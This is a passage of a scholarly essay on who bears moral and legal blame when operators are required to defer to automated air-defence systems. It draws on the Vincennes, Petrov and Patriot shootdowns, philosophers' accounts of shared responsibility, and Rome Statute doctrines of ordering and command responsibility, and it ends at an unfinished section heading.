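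Rogers had announced that he would engage at 20 nautical miles, and his air-warfare officer asked him to, but he waited because the aircraft was giving off no military radar signals. He fired when it was about ten miles away. A captain who thought only of avoiding Brindel's fate would probably have fired sooner.

Aegis's recorded data correctly showed an aircraft climbing steadily and transmitting a civilian identification code, but sailors told Captain Rogers that it was descending and had sent a code associated with Iranian F-14s. Fogarty concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the system's data. So the Vincennes case is nearly the reverse of the Patriot shootdowns, and more deference to the machine could have saved the airliner. When the findings leaked, Time ran an article titled *Blaming Men Not Machines*.

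The crew's equipment still made the mistakes easier to make. The large screens in front of the captain could not show altitude, so he depended on what others told him. When an operator selected the Airbus, the device that read identification codes kept picking up signals from near the airport as the plane flew away, and it probably detected a military aircraft on the ground. Fogarty recommended fixing both features. *Machine Failing* lists the Vincennes among accidents that began in software development, because the Navy's suppliers heard from sailors too late to rethink a design.

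It is also uncertain whether correct reports would have saved the airliner. General George Crist, who led Central Command, thought the false report of a descent may have been pivotal. Crowe doubted it. The crew had already labelled the track "unknown, assumed enemy" as it left the Iranian coast, and Crowe wrote that Rogers had to treat it as a threat until someone proved otherwise. If Crowe is right, the crew did defer, but to a default assumption in their procedures rather than a computer's recommendation. Fogarty served on Crist's staff, so the officers who judged the captain were not independent of the command that had sent him there. But Crist and Crowe disagreed in print about how much the altitude report mattered, which makes a coordinated whitewash less likely.

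Fogarty recommended no discipline. Crist issued a letter of censure to the air-warfare officer for passing on reports he could have checked on his own console, but the Secretary of Defense withdrew the letter on Crowe's advice. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* identified the officer as Commander Lustig. Rogers later received a medal for his time in command.

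Two men who failed to fire lost their careers, while nobody who fired on an airliner received a lasting penalty. Other captains in the Gulf would learn from this that firing by mistake was safer for their careers than failing to fire. The difference doesn't prove that the Navy was unfair, because it may have judged each crew by how reasonably it acted on its information. The Stark's officers had warning of the jet and did little to get ready.

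### Petrov

Stanislav Petrov is the usual example of someone who overrode a machine and was right. He was a Soviet lieutenant colonel on duty at a missile-warning centre near Moscow on 26 September 1983, when the computers reported that the United States had launched one missile and then four more. He told his superiors it was a false alarm. The accepted explanation is that the satellites had registered sunlight on high clouds as rocket exhaust.

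The false alarm is well attested, since Petrov's former commander, Yury Votintsev, described it in the 1990s, but most of the detail comes from interviews that Petrov gave years later. Petrov said he had thought five missiles too few for a real attack, that he distrusted the new system, and that ground radars had confirmed nothing. He said he was never sure the alarm was false and put the odds at about even. He also said that his superiors first praised him and then reprimanded him for not keeping up his log during the alarm.

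Petrov's job was to assess the warning and report it. He had no power to launch anything, and Soviet leaders would have decided what to do. Popular versions often overstate his role by saying that he disobeyed an order to launch or prevented a nuclear war single-handedly. In 2006 Russia's mission to the United Nations said that no one person could have started or prevented a nuclear war, because a decision would have needed confirmation from several systems. Russia had an interest in saying so, but Petrov's report was clearly one step among several. Nobody knows what the leaders would have done if he had confirmed the attack.

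Petrov's post required honest assessment, although people admire him as though he went beyond his duty. The test of how much a person can be asked to sacrifice supports the same conclusion. A false report of an attack might have contributed to a war that killed millions, and he could fairly be asked to give up his career to avoid even a small chance of that. If he thought the warning was probably false, or too doubtful to confirm, he had a duty not to confirm it. His composure still deserves praise, because a duty can be very hard to carry out and many people might have failed. Someone who panicked and passed on the computer's warning would have had a good excuse.

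Petrov is a poor model for a Patriot operator, however. If the attack had been real, his report might have delayed Soviet retaliation, but retaliation could not have stopped the missiles already in flight. An air-defence operator who wrongly holds fire lets through a missile she could have stopped, so she needs better evidence than Petrov had. His account of the aftermath is more useful for her case, because he made the right decision and, if he remembered correctly, received a reprimand over paperwork.

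### Orders, duress and mandated deference

The superior-orders defence and duress each cover one thing an operator may lack. Mandated deference can deprive her of knowledge, the option to override, or the ability to override without unfair consequences, and sometimes of all three, so neither defence fits it well.

| Ground | What is missing | Threshold | Effect on blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superior orders | Knowledge that the act is unlawful | A legal duty to obey, no knowledge of the illegality, and an order that is not manifestly unlawful | Can exclude guilt for a war crime. Morally, it excuses only someone who had good reason to trust the order |
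| Duress | An alternative at a fair cost | A threat of imminent death or serious bodily harm. For soldiers who killed innocent people, the Erdemović majority did not accept even this as a full defence | Can exclude guilt under the Rome Statute. Under Erdemović, it only reduces the sentence |
| Mandated deference | An option, if the weapon fires by default too fast to stop; knowledge, if training hid the signs of error; a fair cost, if the penalty for holding fire is grave | No reasonable alternative, judged by what the operator could know and do at the time. The law has no separate test | Excuses fully or in part. Fear for a career alone seldom excuses fully. If the rule was justified and her doubt was ordinary, she did nothing wrong |

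## Whether moral blame moves to the commanders who issued the doctrine

Central Command disciplined nobody for the Tornado shootdown. The crew probably had no reasonable alternative, but two airmen still died after the Army had taught its crews to trust a computer whose criteria were too broad. It is tempting to conclude that the blame belongs to whoever told the crews to trust it. In full, the argument runs:

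1. The doctrine left the operator without a reasonable alternative to firing, so she is not to blame.
2. The issuing commander, meaning whoever drafted, approved or imposed the rule, could foresee that crews following it would fire on the wrong targets.
3. The commander had reasonable alternatives to issuing the rule.
4. So the blame for the wrongful engagement is the commander's.

### Testing the premises

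The first premise is true of some operators and false of others under the same rule. An operator who has time to act and clearly sees a track climbing away may still have a reasonable alternative. Where an operator has none, the doctrine may not be the reason. The crew that shot down the Tornado also lacked a proper link to headquarters, and the aircraft's transponder did not respond. If a crew would have had no time to check under any rule, the commander who issued the rule did not deprive them of an alternative. The commander's critics have to show that a better rule, or better training, would probably have given the crew another option. They can plausibly show this for the Tornado if the crew had a minute, because soldiers who had practised on false alarms would have had a reason to wait, but it is much harder to show if the crew had ten seconds.

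The second premise is too weak, because commanders can foresee mistakes even under good rules. In the hypothetical battery whose recommendations are wrong 1% of the time, a commander who justifiably forbids overriding knows that his crews will fire on some friendly aircraft they could have spared. To blame him, a critic would have to show he could foresee that his rule would cause more deaths, or distribute risk less fairly, than another rule he could have chosen.

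The seriousness of a commander's fault also depends on what he foresaw. Devitt (2022), a researcher at the University of Queensland, uses a standard distinction between recklessness and negligence. A reckless person can foresee a harm and does nothing to prevent it, while a negligent person fails to consider harm that was probable. A commander is reckless if he reads that the system misclassifies friendly aircraft and changes nothing, and negligent if he never asks whether anybody has tested it against friendly aircraft. Accusing him of recklessness requires evidence that the warning reached him, and the public record of 2003 does not establish which senior officers read the reports of false tracks.

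The four tests for the operator's alternatives also apply to the third premise. A commander usually passes them more easily because he has months to ask questions and order trials. But an officer who takes over half-trained crews a week before an invasion may have only bad rules to choose from.

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion does not follow as it stands. The first premise shows that the operator is not to blame, and the other two show that the commander was wrong to issue the rule. He would have been just as wrong if the operator had also been careless, and he was already wrong before any aircraft appeared on her screen.

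### Whether there is a fixed amount of blame

Saying that blame "moves" wrongly suggests that each wrongful death comes with a fixed amount of it, so that whatever the operator does not bear must fall on someone else. Compensation works this way. If a family is owed a million dollars and the manufacturer pays 400,000, the army owes the rest. But a murderer who recruits nine helpers is not a tenth as guilty as he would have been alone. If blame were divided like compensation, a commander could halve his own blame for a reckless rule by persuading a colleague to sign it too. People can also die with nobody to blame, as in an earthquake.

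The idea of a fixed amount of blame also appears in debates about autonomous weapons. Oimann and Salatino (2025), of Belgium's Royal Military Academy, ask whether commanders can take responsibility for what such weapons do, as they do for the acts of subordinates. They distinguish responsibility for deploying a machine from responsibility for the outcome of its actions. A commander can bear the first, but part of the second seems left over, because nobody can blame a machine as they could a human subordinate.

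Oimann and Salatino also report a reply by the philosophers Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp. They argue that blame seems left over only if one expects to find as much of it in the actual case as would have been fitting in a similar case with a human culprit, and they see no good reason to make that comparison. Their reply seems right, and it also applies to mandated deference. A crew that knowingly shot down a friendly Tornado would deserve a great deal of blame, but an inquiry need not find as much among people who did not know what they were shooting at.

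### Transfer, sharing and independent faults

The idea that blame transfers to the commander is most nearly true when he uses an operator as a tool. Suppose he wants an airliner destroyed and falsely tells the crew that civilian flights have stopped. They have good reason to believe him, and they fire. He is as guilty as if he had launched the missile himself. Strictly speaking, no blame has moved, because the crew never had any. But "transfer" describes the result well enough, since he bears all the blame for what they did.

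Most commanders who require deference are not deceiving anyone and, like their crews, want to protect the base, which makes it more plausible that they share the blame. Miller (2025), a philosopher at Charles Sturt University in Australia, treats collective responsibility as joint responsibility. People act jointly when each does their own part believing that together they will achieve a goal they share. In his example, a soldier reports a man burying a bomb, a drone crew studies the video, the commander gives the order and the operator fires. Each is responsible for their own part and, jointly with the others, for the man's death.

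In Miller's example, the man really is burying a bomb. Suppose instead that he is a farmer digging a ditch, that the video shows this, and that nobody watches it carefully. Then everyone who had the video and the chance to object is to blame for his death. The commander's blame does not reduce the operator's, because each is answerable for the whole outcome.

The idea of shared blame works less well for people who never acted together. A staff officer who drafted a firing manual ten years ago has no common plan with the crew that follows it now. Miller says people jointly determine rules of engagement and operating procedures, but that links the people who wrote the rules to one another more clearly than to a crew they never met.

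The commander and the operator may both be at fault, and it is often more accurate to judge each one's fault independently. In 2018 an experimental Uber car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Arizona. By Devitt's account, the software kept changing its classification of her. Uber had made the safety settings less sensitive because they distracted its test drivers, and a year earlier it had cut the number of people in each car from two to one. The remaining driver was on her phone. Looking at a phone was no less careless because Uber had left her alone with a machine that seldom failed, and her carelessness does not excuse Uber's decision.

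Sometimes neither fault is present, as when the invented battery follows its justified ban on overriding. An operator with an ordinary doubt fires on a misclassified aircraft, and two people die. The commander estimated the error rate honestly and chose the rule that would save the most lives, and the operator had no good reason to depart from it. The deaths were terrible luck, and nobody is to blame. The force still owes the victims' families an explanation and compensation, and it has to keep checking that the rule suits the conditions.

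In most cases of mandated deference, the best starting point is to treat each person's fault as independent, because an inquiry can then judge each person on what they knew and could do. This approach also makes sense of near misses. If two commanders issue the same reckless rule and only one's battery shoots down a friendly aircraft, both were equally reckless, though only one is responsible for deaths.

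### What the commander needed to know and could have done

A commander can make a rule of deference safer in at least four ways, each of which depends on information he would have to seek out.

| Measure | What he needs to know | The Patriot record |
|---|---|---|
| Test the weapon and its crew together | How often the system misclassifies friendly aircraft, and how often crews notice | Tests had shown misclassification, but nobody tested whether operators could catch it |
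| Limit the rule to certain threats | Which weapons the enemy has and which friendly aircraft resemble them | The criteria for anti-radiation missiles covered types from all over the world |
| Allow a short delay | How long a crew can wait and still stop the missile | Units put launchers on standby only after the Tornado shootdown |
| Protect operators who override | Whether crews expect trouble if they hold fire | No public record of such protection, or of anyone punished for holding fire |

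Limiting the rule to the missiles that Iraq was likely to have would probably have had few drawbacks. A commander could also have promised in one sentence that nobody would suffer for an honest decision to hold fire. That promise would have done little for the crew that shot down the Tornado, since they seem to have had no doubts, but it could matter a great deal to a crew that was unsure.

Testing and delay have greater drawbacks. Realistic trials need friendly aircraft, interference and crews who do not know what is coming. A delay that is safe against a slow drone may be fatal against a ballistic missile. After the second shootdown, the Air Force made battery crews ask permission to fire, and it was lucky that Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles. If one had hit a barracks that week, critics would have asked why the crews had to wait for permission.

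Devitt suggests an easier test, which is to interview operators about decisions they have made with the system. Investigators would ask when operators felt free to apply their own judgment, when they felt capable of deciding, and when they stopped feeling responsible. If everyone in a battery reports never feeling free to question a classification, the commander learns before any accident that their power to override the system is mostly nominal. The answers would not prove that operators had no alternative, because people can misjudge their own freedom, but the commander could no longer claim that he had no way of knowing.

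### When the commander was also following doctrine

A battalion commander who imposes a rule to trust the system may say that he received it from above, just as the operator received it from him. If that excuses the operator, it may also excuse the commander, and then the general above him. The excuse could in principle reach a minister, who might say that he relied on his generals.

The excuse of having no reasonable alternative usually gets weaker further up the chain of command. An operator has seconds to act and a unit procedure she must obey. A battalion commander has days or weeks, and American doctrine expressly leaves him to judge whether it suits his situation. A general can order trials, delay a deployment or refuse to certify a crew. Each commander has options that the person below lacked, so the operator's lack of a reasonable alternative is little evidence that the commanders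 lacked one too.

Knowledge does not always increase with rank, however. The officer who wrote daily reports of false tracks in 2003 knew more about the danger than the Secretary of Defense did, and he seems to have done what he could by reporting it. If somebody higher up read the reports and had the power to change the rule, that person does not have the same excuse. If nobody read the reports because it was nobody's job, whoever organised the headquarters that way may be at fault, though probably for negligence rather than recklessness.

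There may also be no commander who issued the doctrine. Hawley attributes the instruction to trust Patriot to the Army's culture, and cultures can form without a decision. Instructors repeat what their own instructors taught them, and success in one war makes everybody more confident in the next. The first instructor who told a class to trust the computer probably did nothing wrong. Senior officers could still be to blame for tolerating the habit once they had reason to question it, as they had after Hawley's 1992 warning if they read it.

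### Many hands

When many people contribute to a result, it may be impossible to find one person whose contribution explains it. In a 1996 essay that Devitt discusses, Helen Nissenbaum listed this "problem of many hands" as one of four barriers to accountability for computer systems. The others were the habit of treating bugs as inevitable, the ease of blaming the computer, and companies owning software without accepting liability for it.

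For a rule of deference, the drafters, approvers, ministers and suppliers had different things to find out and pass on:

- A drafter turns test results and tactical advice into a text. He seldom has the power to impose it, but he knows what he left out. If the tests covered only missile raids, he ought to say so in the draft.
- An approver has to ask about exactly that. He may reasonably trust a specialist's figures, but signing a rule without asking whether there are any figures is negligent.
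- Ministers rarely see a firing procedure. They influence it by setting deadlines and budgets and by deciding whether to send a weapon into crowded airspace. A minister who demands faster deployment, and hears that this means skipping the trials, shares the blame for what the trials would have revealed.
- Suppliers know how the software classifies objects and where it fails. A supplier that hides an error rate may be more to blame than anyone in uniform, because commanders further down the line will base honest decisions on false information.

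Suppliers also have a commercial reason to leave final responsibility with the customer. Devitt examines a marketing video in which the US company Palantir promises that its military AI platform has guardrails and keeps a secure record of what operators and the AI do. The public material does not explain how an operator could check the information the system gives her. A log of her approvals would help an inquiry, but if she had no way to check that information, the log would mostly record who gave the approval.

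Each person may have behaved acceptably only because they assumed someone else was checking. Patriot's developers relied on operators to catch misclassifications while the Army was teaching operators not to look for them. Neither assumption was absurd by itself, but nobody compared them, and that was the serious omission. The people most open to blame for it are those whose job covered both development and training. Someone who worked on only one and couldn't see what was happening in the other has a better excuse.

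In October 2015 an American gunship struck a hospital run by Médecins Sans Frontières in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 people. The US military punished twelve of the sixteen personnel involved, according to a book by Jessica Donati that Devitt quotes. They included a general, the aircrew and the special forces team on the ground, and the penalties ranged from retraining to removal from command. Médecins Sans Frontières asked who in the chain of command was ultimately responsible and never received an answer. Devitt objects that nobody at higher levels took responsibility for the systems that led to the attack. The general's punishment shows that blame moved some way up the ranks, but punishing people who took part in an attack will tend to leave out those who shaped it months earlier.

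Some writers would blame the organisation itself. Devitt takes this premise from the political scientist Neta Crawford, but acknowledges the objection that an organisation cannot feel guilt or shame. An army can still do some of what people want from a wrongdoer, such as admitting the wrong, paying compensation and changing the rule. But blaming "the Army" is unsatisfactory if inquiries then don't try to find out who read which report.

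Miller proposes designing the responsibilities in advance. Institutions can create a role with a duty that nobody had before, and whoever holds the role is answerable for neglecting it. A force could, for instance, require a named officer to certify every month that the firing rule suits the current threat and air traffic. If the officer signs without looking and a crew shoots down a friendly aircraft, the officer will have failed in a clear duty. This does not help with past cases, and the force would have to avoid giving the job to a junior officer with no power to change the rule.

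### Devitt's "cooked apples" and Miller's leaders

Armies often blame civilian deaths on a few "bad apples", soldiers who kill deliberately, or on "mad apples", who have lost the ability to make decisions. Devitt adds "cooked apples", good soldiers whose force puts them in an untenable position by letting machines take over much of the judgment while people remain accountable for the result. Others may then blame these soldiers for things they could not control, or the soldiers may blame themselves.

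Under Devitt's conditions for blame, a person has to understand the situation, be able to intervene, and control their own decision. A badly informed person is not to blame unless they kept themselves uninformed. Doctrine that requires operators to defer to automated weapons can undermine all three conditions.

On this view, the force is to blame when it could have predicted the difficulty. Devitt's best example is British naval radar operators, who missed more signals as their watches went on. Researchers have studied this decline in attention since the Second World War, so an organisation should not expect instant vigilance from people who have watched a quiet screen for hours. Patriot crews were in much the same position, with long hours of boredom and one minute of panic.

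Crawford makes a similar point about civilian deaths in general. She distinguishes genuine accidents from systemic harm and from harm that is foreseeable, though unintended, given a force's rules of engagement, weapons and tactics. Armies tend to classify systemic harm as accidental, and so overlook policies they could change. A first shootdown caused by broad criteria may look like an accident, but it is difficult to describe the next one that way if the criteria stay the same.

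Miller is more concerned with the decision to field a weapon. If leaders deployed an autonomous weapon that they knew, or should have known, would have unpredictable results, they are morally responsible for the unjust harm that follows. Designers, manufacturers and operators who had the same information share that responsibility. Miller thinks the risk of using an unpredictable weapon may be acceptable if, for example, the weapon cannot change its behaviour during a mission, has a small warhead and a short range, and operates where there are no civilians.

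His argument is mainly about weapons that learn, which Patriot did not do in 2003. But an operator who does not know when a system will misclassify an aircraft has much the same problem whether or not the system learns. The condition about civilians has a counterpart in air defence, since a commander can ask how many friendly aircraft will fly through the area the battery covers.

One objection is that both accounts let operators off too easily. Almost everyone in an armed force works under pressure and with incomplete information, so if a bad environment excuses people, it could excuse nearly all of them. Operators who expect their superiors to be blamed may also take less care. The objection has some force against Devitt. She concedes that the Uber driver could have prevented the death by watching the road, but describes the driver as "cooked" because research on attention shows how unrealistic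 it was to expect her to do so. But an operator whose attention drifts after hours of monitoring has an excuse that one who chooses to look at a phone or watch a film does not.

Miller assigns operators much more responsibility. He argues that a superior's authority does not necessarily cancel a subordinate's responsibility, and says that operators "freely choose to 'pull the trigger'". In the policy note *Collective Moral Responsibility, Institutionalisation and Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems (LAWS)* (2025), he considers a ship whose weapon fires by itself at a squadron of attacking aircraft. The operator cannot judge each aircraft, but she can stop the whole process, and she is responsible if she fails to do so when required. His later article adds a single attacker that arrives too fast for anyone to make an informed and reliable decision to override the weapon, although overriding it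 would be physically possible. There he stresses the responsibility of the commanders who decided to use the weapon.

So Miller is not too lenient, because he excuses operators in roughly the cases where they lack a reasonable alternative. If anything, "freely choose" is too strong for someone whose training and orders all favor the same choice. As for the worry about careless operators, if commanders and operators have independent faults, holding a commander to account does not reduce the blame for an operator who never looks at her screen.

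### How people assign blame

In three surveys reported in *AI in the Sky*, Malle, Thapa Magar and Scheutz (2019) asked ordinary people to judge a decision about a planned missile strike on a terrorist compound. A human drone pilot, an AI or an autonomous drone either launched the strike, endangering a child, or cancelled it and risked a terrorist attack. Of the participants asked about the AI, 72% were comfortable judging it morally, compared with about half of those asked about the drone.

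Participants who were willing to judge the machines applied the same norms to them as to the pilot. *May Machines Take Lives to Save Lives?* (Malle and Scheutz, 2021) reports the same for similar research in general. But participants blamed the pilot and the machines differently, depending on whether they launched or cancelled. The researchers think this is because people more readily see a human as part of a social structure, here the military chain of command, which can justify his actions.

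If that explanation is right, a pilot who launches with his superiors' support should be partly protected from blame, while one who cancels has to defend the decision as his own. A machine that launches would get less of this protection. The public might then add to the pressure to fire on an operator who is required to defer to the weapon, because the rule would protect her if she followed it and count against her if she did not. The surveys do not test this directly, because their pilot knows about the child and has to weigh one risk against another, while a Patriot operator has usually misidentified the target.

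Oimann and Salatino report an experiment in which Markus Kneer and Markus Christen asked people in Japan, Germany and the United States about a commander who sends an autonomous weapon that commits a war crime. Japanese participants held the commander equally responsible whether he had sent the machine or a human pilot. Germans and Americans held him more responsible when he had sent the machine. In all three countries, though, participants held him less responsible than a human pilot who committed the same crime, and many were willing to blame the weapon itself.

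Participants therefore did not simply shift the pilot's blame to the commander. Oimann and Salatino see a risk that commanders will exploit this by delegating more to machines and then blaming them. A commander who keeps an operator at the console can blame the operator too.

The evidence on the operator's side is mixed. In studies that Oimann and Salatino cite, people blamed humans who monitor an AI less than they blamed members of all-human teams. This seems to conflict with Elish's moral crumple zone, in which the nearby human takes too much of the blame. Both could be true, because survey participants read a short, complete description, while newspaper readers may learn only that an operator made an error. The organisations involved also have an interest in who is blamed, unlike survey participants.

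An experiment closer to mandated deference would ask people to judge operators who were ordered to follow a machine's advice and either followed or rejected it. *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* uses a promising set-up in which military cadets play drone operators and decide whether to attack, given the enemies present and the risk to bystanders. It examines whether an AI's "moral behavior" affects the cadets' choices and their sense of agency. Researchers could show recordings of such decisions to other people and ask whom they blame.

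As Oimann and Salatino point out, commanders can be responsible even if the public does not blame them and they do not feel responsible, so the surveys do not settle who deserves blame. They are more useful as a warning to boards of inquiry. Members who share the public's intuitions may be too ready to excuse an operator who followed the rule and too suspicious of one who did not.

### What the operator still owes

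An operator who is not to blame for a shootdown has still played a part in killing people, and so has some obligations. The most urgent is to report what happened, because another crew may face the same fault within days. The F/A-18 was shot down ten days after the Tornado. She should tell investigators what the screen showed, what she noticed and whether she had doubts, even if the doubts make her look worse. Her commander has the same duty to report on the rule and the warnings he received. If she sees the same fault again and keeps quiet, she may be to blame for the next death even though she was not to blame for the first.

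The philosopher Bernard Williams described a lorry driver who, through no fault of his own, runs over a child. In *Conscientious Centaurs* (2025), Jonathan Alexander, a US Navy officer, uses the case to explain how people who operate autonomous weapons may feel about deaths they could not control. The driver should feel more regret than a bystander does, and there would be something wrong with him if he did not. Alexander also quotes David Sussman, who thinks that others should excuse the driver but that he should resist their attempts to do so.

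Sussman's advice could be dangerous for a soldier. Alexander's main concern is moral injury, lasting damage to a person's conscience from doing, witnessing or failing to prevent something that violates their values. The psychiatrist Jonathan Shay defined it as a betrayal of what is right by someone with legitimate authority. That definition fits an operator whose superiors told her to trust a system they had reason to doubt. She may need them to say explicitly that they were at fault, because she is likely to go on blaming herself as long as they stay silent.

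Alexander notes that commanders can also carry a moral burden for what people under them do. A commander whose justified rule led to a death has reason to feel regret much like the driver's. A commander whose rule was reckless owes more than regret, including an admission to both the crew and the families.

The operator can tell a dead airman's parents that she fired the missile and is sorry for their loss without saying that she did wrong. Some families would value this and others would not want to meet her, so it should happen only if both she and the family want it. She cannot apologise on behalf of the people who wrote the rule, and an army that sent her alone to do so would be using her decency to protect them.

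## Legal routes to the commanders who issued the doctrine

Suppose a colonel commands an air-defence battery in a war between two countries. He has read a test report showing that 2% of the system's recommendations to fire were against civilian aircraft. He still approves and imposes a rule, drafted by a staff major, that crews must fire whenever the system recommends it. Weeks later, the system classifies an airliner as a missile, an operator fires, and 40 passengers die.

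To convict the colonel, a prosecutor would need an offence that fits what he did. The Rome Statute offers three possible routes, and his own country's military law offers a fourth. The operator honestly thought she was firing at a missile, so she probably committed no war crime, and that may also protect the colonel from conviction.

### Ordering a crime

Article 25(3)(b) of the Rome Statute covers anyone who orders a crime that "occurs or is attempted". The colonel gave an order. The leading ruling on how much a commander must know about an order's likely results comes from the Yugoslavia tribunal.

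Tihomir Blaškić was a Bosnian Croat general whose troops attacked Muslim villages in central Bosnia in 1993. The trial judges held that a commander is guilty of ordering crimes if he knowingly accepts a risk that they will happen. They found, for instance, that Blaškić had taken such a risk by using military police when he knew there were criminals among them. In 2004 the appeal judges at the ICTY rejected this standard. They reasoned that violations are always possible, so the standard would make any commander who issued an order a criminal. Under their own standard, a commander is guilty only if he is aware of a "substantial likelihood" that someone will commit a crime in carrying out the order. They also acquitted Blaškić of many charges, according to the International Crimes Database's *The Prosecutor v. Tihomir Blaškić*.

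The judges did not put a number on "substantial". A 2% chance in a single engagement would hardly qualify, but the colonel's order applies to every engagement while it is in force. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of n engagements hits a civilian aircraft is 1 − 0.98ⁿ.

| Engagements under the order | Chance of hitting at least one civilian aircraft |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2% |
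| 50 | 64% |
| 300 | 99.8% |

"Carrying out" a standing order could mean fighting all the engagements it covers, taken together. If so, a colonel who expects 50 engagements knows that his crews will probably shoot down a civilian aircraft. But the same reasoning would apply to an artillery commander who knows that a few shells in every thousand fall short, which is close to the result the appeal judges wanted to avoid.

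A more serious problem is that the likelihood must be that someone will commit a crime, and attacking a target by honest mistake usually isn't one. The battery could shoot down several airliners by mistake without anyone committing the war crime of attacking civilians.

The route works better if the operator had serious doubts and fired only because of the order. Under the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, attacking civilians "wilfully" is a grave breach, and Spadaro notes that, according to the Red Cross commentary, "wilfully" includes recklessness. A court that applied this standard might find that the operator committed a crime and that the colonel ordered it. Perversely, the colonel would then be safer if he had trained his crews never to doubt the system.

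### Officers who draft an order or pass it on

The major who drafted the rule commands nobody at the battery. The main precedent for officers in his position is the High Command case of 1948, which dealt in part with Hitler's Commando Order of 1942. That order told German forces to kill captured Allied commandos. Walter Warlimont, an operations officer, and Rudolf Lehmann, a senior military lawyer, helped prepare it. Protests from Admiral Canaris and others showed that both men knew the order was criminal, according to the United Nations War Crimes Commission's *Law-Reports of Trials of War Criminals* (1949). The court convicted them, holding that a staff officer commits a crime if he turns a criminal idea into a military order or makes sure the order reaches the units that will carry it out.

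The court was more lenient towards field commanders who received an order from above. Such a commander was guilty only if he passed the order on and either it was criminal on its face or he knew it was criminal. According to the United Nations War Crimes Commission, the Commando Order reached Georg von Küchler's army group, but the evidence did not show that he had passed it on to the units below him.

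The major therefore cannot defend himself just by saying that he had no command. But a rule to follow a machine's recommendations is very different from an order to kill prisoners, and the rule may save lives, so a prosecutor would have to show that the major knew the rule would lead to crimes. If his draft had told crews to fire even on aircraft they recognised as airliners, the order would have been criminal on its face. The major, the colonel and anyone who knowingly passed it on could then be guilty.

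If the major hid the test results, officers who passed the rule on would have a better defence, since they could presume somebody had checked its legality. The colonel cannot use that defence as easily because he had read the report.

### Committing a crime through the operator

Under Article 25(3)(a) of the Rome Statute, a person can commit a crime "through another person, regardless of whether that other person is criminally responsible". A commander can therefore be liable even if the operator is innocent. The provision clearly covers a commander who tricks a crew into destroying an airliner.

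The colonel's control over the operator is less complete. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons and Command Responsibility* (Buchan and Tsagourias, 2020) gives the example of a commander who controls the will of the person carrying out the crime. The colonel did not deceive or threaten the operator, although his rule left her little choice. Judges at the International Criminal Court have also applied this form of liability to leaders of organisations whose members obey almost automatically. A battery that has drilled its crews to fire without question fits that description fairly well.

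The case against the colonel fails because of his own state of mind. He wanted to destroy missiles. Under Article 30, he also intends a result he does not want if he knows it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". The Court's appeal judges interpreted this as virtual certainty in the case of Thomas Lubanga, a Congolese militia leader convicted of using child soldiers. A 2% chance is far below that. If the tests had shown that almost every target the system recommended was a civilian aircraft, the case would probably succeed.

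A prosecutor might argue that the colonel was virtually certain that his crews would hit at least one civilian aircraft over 300 engagements. A court would probably reply that the crime is intentionally directing a particular attack at civilians, and that he was not close to certain that any particular attack would hit them. Combining the risk across all engagements would make even a careful commander guilty of a war crime if the war lasted long enough.

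### Command responsibility

Command responsibility makes superiors liable for failing to prevent or punish crimes by their subordinates. Article 28 of the Rome Statute sets a lower standard of knowledge than Article 30. A military commander is liable if he knew or "should have known" that his forces were committing or about to commit crimes. A civilian superior, such as a defence minister, is liable only if he knew or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated this.

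The colonel has the effective control that Article 28 requires, but the major does not, so Article 28 cannot make him liable for drafting the rule. The colonel also had practical ways to reduce the danger. Spadaro suggests that commanders could train operators to recognise malfunctions and shut the weapon down, choose the level of automation for each mission, and limit where and for how long crews use the weapon. Commanders could also collect reports on each attack. The colonel's rule undermines the training, because an operator who recognises a malfunction still has to fire.

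But command responsibility requires a crime by a subordinate, and Spadaro argues that the crime must be complete, including the required state of mind. Scholars have debated whether a superior is liable when the subordinate has a defence. According to Chantal Meloni, whom Spadaro discusses, a superior is not liable if the subordinate's act was justified, but can be liable for failing to prevent or report an act that was merely excused, because that act is still unlawful. An operator who honestly mistakes an airliner for a missile never had the intent that the crime requires, so her case fits neither category.

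The operator's state of mind therefore affects each of the three routes differently. In the table, "open" means only that her state of mind does not rule out the colonel's conviction. He must still have had the required knowledge or intent himself.

| The operator | Ordering | Through another person | Command responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honestly believes she is firing at a missile | Probably closed, because no crime occurs | Open | Closed, on Spadaro's view |
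| Knows it is an airliner but fires under a threat of death | Probably open, because an excuse does not undo the crime | Open | Open for failing to prevent the crime, on Meloni's view |
| Knows it is an airliner and fires willingly | Open | Open if the colonel controlled her | Open |

Spadaro describes one way a commander could become liable after a malfunction causes a first unlawful attack. That attack puts the commander and the operators on notice that the weapon is faulty. If an operator then commits a war crime with it, the commander may be responsible for not preventing the crime. To avoid this, the commander might have to take the weapon out of service until it is fixed.

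This would not help much against the colonel, because the test report had put him on notice before the first death. Telling the next operator that the system is wrong 2% of the time would not tell her that the track on her screen is an airliner. The warning might make it reckless for her to fire without checking, but it would not mean she intended to attack civilians.

### Treating the weapon as the subordinate

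Buchan and Tsagourias propose extending command responsibility to cover autonomous cyber weapons. Their example is Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz nuclear site and could not communicate with its operators after it was deployed. They argue that a commander's relationship with such a weapon resembles his relationship with his soldiers, because both can make their own decisions within limits set by an organised system of command. The commander controls soldiers by personal and institutional means and the weapon by technical ones.

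They also hold, according to Spadaro, that the weapon need only commit the harmful act, without a guilty mind. If courts accepted this, the colonel would be much easier to convict, because he knew that the weapon sometimes selected civilian aircraft and he ordered the people who might have stopped it not to try. But the proposal fits only a battery in automatic mode, where the weapon fires by itself. In approval mode the operator carries out the attack, so the prosecutor would still have to deal with her innocence.

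Spadaro rejects the proposal because controlling a tool is different from controlling people. Armies also limit where and when they use other weapons, which nobody regards as subordinates. A commander must also punish offenders or report them to the authorities, and he cannot do either to a machine. She doubts that changing the law would help. In her view, a new rule that held a commander liable when no human subordinate had committed a crime would punish whoever was nominally in control for mere negligence. She quotes the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof, who thinks it unjust to convict commanders for a weapon's unpredictable actions.

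Crootof's objection is weak in the colonel's case, because the colonel could predict that the system would make such mistakes, though not when. Spadaro's point about punishment is stronger. Command responsibility exists to make superiors discipline the people under them, and much of it makes no sense when the subordinate is a machine. The doctrine is also an indirect way to hold the colonel responsible, since his main fault was giving an order rather than failing to supervise a weapon.

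### Whether taking a known risk is enough

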